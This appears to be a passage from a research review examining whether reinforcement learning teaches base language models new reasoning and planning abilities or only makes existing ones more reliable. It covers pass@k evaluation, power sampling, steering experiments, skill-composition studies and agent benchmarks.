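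*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still argues that pass@k is unreliable, because base models often reach correct answers through incorrect or incomplete reasoning. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on this measure the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. The hand checks show that lucky guesses can't explain all of the base models' successes, but they cover too few problems to show how much guessing inflates the pass@k curves.

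In practice, if a model is right 2% of the time, somebody also has to find the correct answers among the wrong ones. VAL could do this for Blocksworld plans, so pass@k is a reasonable measure of a planner that works with a verifier, but a poor one for a model that has to act on its first plan.

Yue and colleagues gave the base models no demonstrations so that the base and reasoning-trained models would receive the same prompt. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it probably understates what a base model could do with a good few-shot prompt.

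### Sampling whole solutions

Changing how a base model is sampled can improve its answers without a verifier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes probable solutions more probable. If so, one could get the same effect without training, by sampling each complete text $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for that text and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. They call this power sampling and use $\alpha=4$.

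Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin with step A, which has one continuation, or with step B, which has two. The text that starts with A has a probability of 40%, and the two that start with B have 30% each. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.6^4$, so it picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so it picks A 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones, which is a limited form of looking ahead.

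Nobody can list all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by rewriting:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program replaces the current text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$
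where $q$ is the probability of getting from one text to the other by rewriting.
4. After ten such rounds, the model adds the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. *Power-SMC* (2026), which describes a later method, reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Karan and Du's table compares single answers from two base models with single answers from the same models after GRPO training on mathematics only. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

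| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% and 86% of the gap between ordinary sampling and the trained models. But lowering the temperature alone closed 67% and 54%, which means much of the gap came from random choices that spoiled solutions the models could have written.

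The method did much less for newer models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on two Qwen3 base models and Llama 3.2 3B, it closed only 18 to 27% of the gap on MATH500. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature, which explains some of the difference but not all of it. In Karan and Du's experiments, the method closed 61% and 70% of the gap even when measured from the low-temperature scores.

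On AIME, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain. The share of answers that ended in repetition roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Power sampling may be inherently prone to this, because it favors text to which the model assigns high probability, and repetitive text is highly predictable. On harder problems, the most probable solution may also be wrong.

### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

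In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model could do the individual steps if something else decided when to take them. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, according to its activations. A kind might consist of sentences that check a result, for example. For each one they trained a steering vector, which pushes the base model towards writing that kind of sentence. The two models then worked on the same text:

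1. If both preferred the same next token, the program used it.
2. If they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of sentence was due.
3. The program added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chose the token.

For four pairs in which the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning alone, the steered base models closed 76% of the gap on average, with steering on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. That average is somewhat inflated because it includes easy problems and very small models, whose reasoning versions had gained little on the harder tests. On competition mathematics, the base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters closed between 49% and 60% of the gap. Picking the kind of sentence at random reduced the share closed to 20–28%, and steering with random vectors made the models perform worse than no steering.

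Steering closed only 11% of the gap for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. Perhaps imitation had taught them steps that the base models didn't have. That fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may also be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

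They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. This is an important skill for planning, because much of planning is deciding when to check a result, set a subgoal or abandon an approach. In this experiment, the trained model made those decisions.

Zhang and colleagues generated text with Qwen3-4B's base model but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, a recovery of 90.5% of the gain from training. The answers also became nearly twice as long, because the base model continued from each substituted token.

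The trained model always started with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further intervention, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often used "Wait", but inserting that word into the base model's solutions by fixed rules cut its accuracy by more than half. When the base model started with "Alright" and used its own first choice at the positions where the two models disagreed, it reached only 14.7%. So both the choice of inserted token and its position mattered. It's hard to say what the useful decisions had in common, since about three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording.

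The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, more than the trained model's 61.4%. The improvement apparently doesn't require losing variety. But the mixture uses both models at every step, so its results can't show what the base model would do alone.

### When reinforcement learning finds something new

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to combine steps that it knows but has never put together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52817 gives 28175 and then 58175. Qu trained small models on each operation separately until they were essentially perfect at both, gave some models a few examples of combinations, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table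 shows the results on new combinations of two to four operations.

| Model | Examples of combinations | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5%, 31% | 7%, 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 48% | 0%, 50% |

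Knowing both operations wasn't enough for the two Qwen models, which never found a full solution to learn from. Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began, and these few successes were enough to start the process. After that, the range of problems the models could solve in 64 attempts grew along with their reliability, which would not be expected if training only made them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

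Yue and colleagues' results and Qu's are therefore compatible. Training mainly improves reliability when a base model already solves most problems in a few hundred attempts, and it can make new solutions accessible when full solutions are rare but possible. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Models that had learned only the component skills gained an advantage from reinforcement learning that lasted up to 512 attempts. When fine-tuning had already covered the combined task, the model without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts.

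Countdown, the game of making a target number, gives a less artificial example. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B+C or a longer version of it. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

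Longer training may also matter. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model's training score jumped at around 200 of 300 updates, so a shorter run would have missed most of the improvement. The trained model wrote correct programs for 60 to 70% of tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, but for almost none that required simulating a new kind of behaviour. *OMEGA* (2025) found even less transfer in mathematics, where reinforcement learning strengthened separate skills but brought only small gains on problems that combined them, and almost none on problems that required a new strategy. Extra updates don't always help, since Yue and colleagues' longer run narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

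### Agents and plans

An agent can use what it finds in one step to choose the next, and making more attempts can't replace this ability. For example, it has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model before and after reinforcement learning on 100 questions of this type, with 64 attempts at each and up to five rounds of searching or answering per attempt. The model solved 77 questions at least once before this training and 81 after it, gaining five and losing one.

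Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of what the agent can do. But gaining five questions and losing one could easily be chance. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so some problems evidently switch between solved and unsolved at random. A question that a model answers correctly 2% of the time has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

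The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. A model fine-tuned to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. But all three versions come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already post-trained, so the experiment can't show what pretraining alone provides.

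On planning benchmarks, including Blocksworld, *CARL* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning improved models more than fine-tuning did. It suggests this is because the plans used for fine-tuning often come without reasoning, and because they show only one of several valid solutions, which a model may memorise. This result doesn't show how often a base model would have found a valid plan in a few hundred attempts. No comparison of that kind seems to have been published for Blocksworld, although VAL would make it easy to check the plans.

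Direct tests of base models as few-shot agents are also scarce, and the 2022 ReAct experiment with PaLM is still one of the clearest. Developers now tend to use indirect tests instead. *APTBench* (2025), which describes itself as the first feasible way to measure the agent potential of base models, turns records of successful agents into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. In one type of question, the model picks the correct plan from a list. These questions are convenient during pretraining, but recognising a good plan is easier than writing one, and the model never has to deal with the results of its own actions.

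### Emergent abilities and the changing base model

An older debate about what pretraining provides was about model size rather than post-training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Lu and colleagues (2024) replied that these apparent abilities come from in-context learning. On this view, a larger model gets better at using its prompt rather than acquiring a separate ability to reason.

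A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), supports part of this. It describes experiments in which further pretraining on a new language almost eliminated in-context learning within 2,000 updates. That loss, rather than a failure to learn the language, kept other abilities from appearing. The survey also notes that in-context learning can improve gradually, so it need not produce the sudden jumps that made emergence seem mysterious.

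Lu and colleagues' position is incomplete as an account of reasoning models. Yue and colleagues gave a base model and its reasoning-trained version the same prompt, with no demonstrations, and the reasoning-trained version did much better on a single attempt. Since the prompt was the same, the difference comes from changes to the weights. Even for a base model, in-context learning explains how a prompt brings out a skill but not how the model got the skill.

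That depends on the pretraining text, which has changed a lot since GPT-3. *APTBench* counts every stage before post-training as pretraining, including those meant to strengthen agent skills. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes an "agentic pre-training" stage and reports that its two-billion-parameter base model scores close to Qwen3's four-billion-parameter base model on tests of agent skills. Qu cites research in which extra pretraining on text full of checking and backtracking helped a model that had plateaued under reinforcement learning to improve again. All these models may count as base models, but the pretraining of some included kinds of training that earlier models received only in post-training, if at all.

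This might also explain why "Alright" helped Qwen3 so much, though Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it. If Qwen3's pretraining data included worked solutions that start with this word, the word would lead the model to continue with that kind of text, just as a few biographies led GPT-3 to supply a nationality.

Some researchers use "base model" even more loosely, for whatever model they start from. One of Karan and Du's three "base models" was Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and Zhai and colleagues' was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both had already learned to follow instructions. Even when the label is accurate, it only rules out later training. To show that a model learned to plan from ordinary text, researchers would have to search its pretraining data for reasoning traces and agent logs, which they usually can't do outside open projects such as OLMo.
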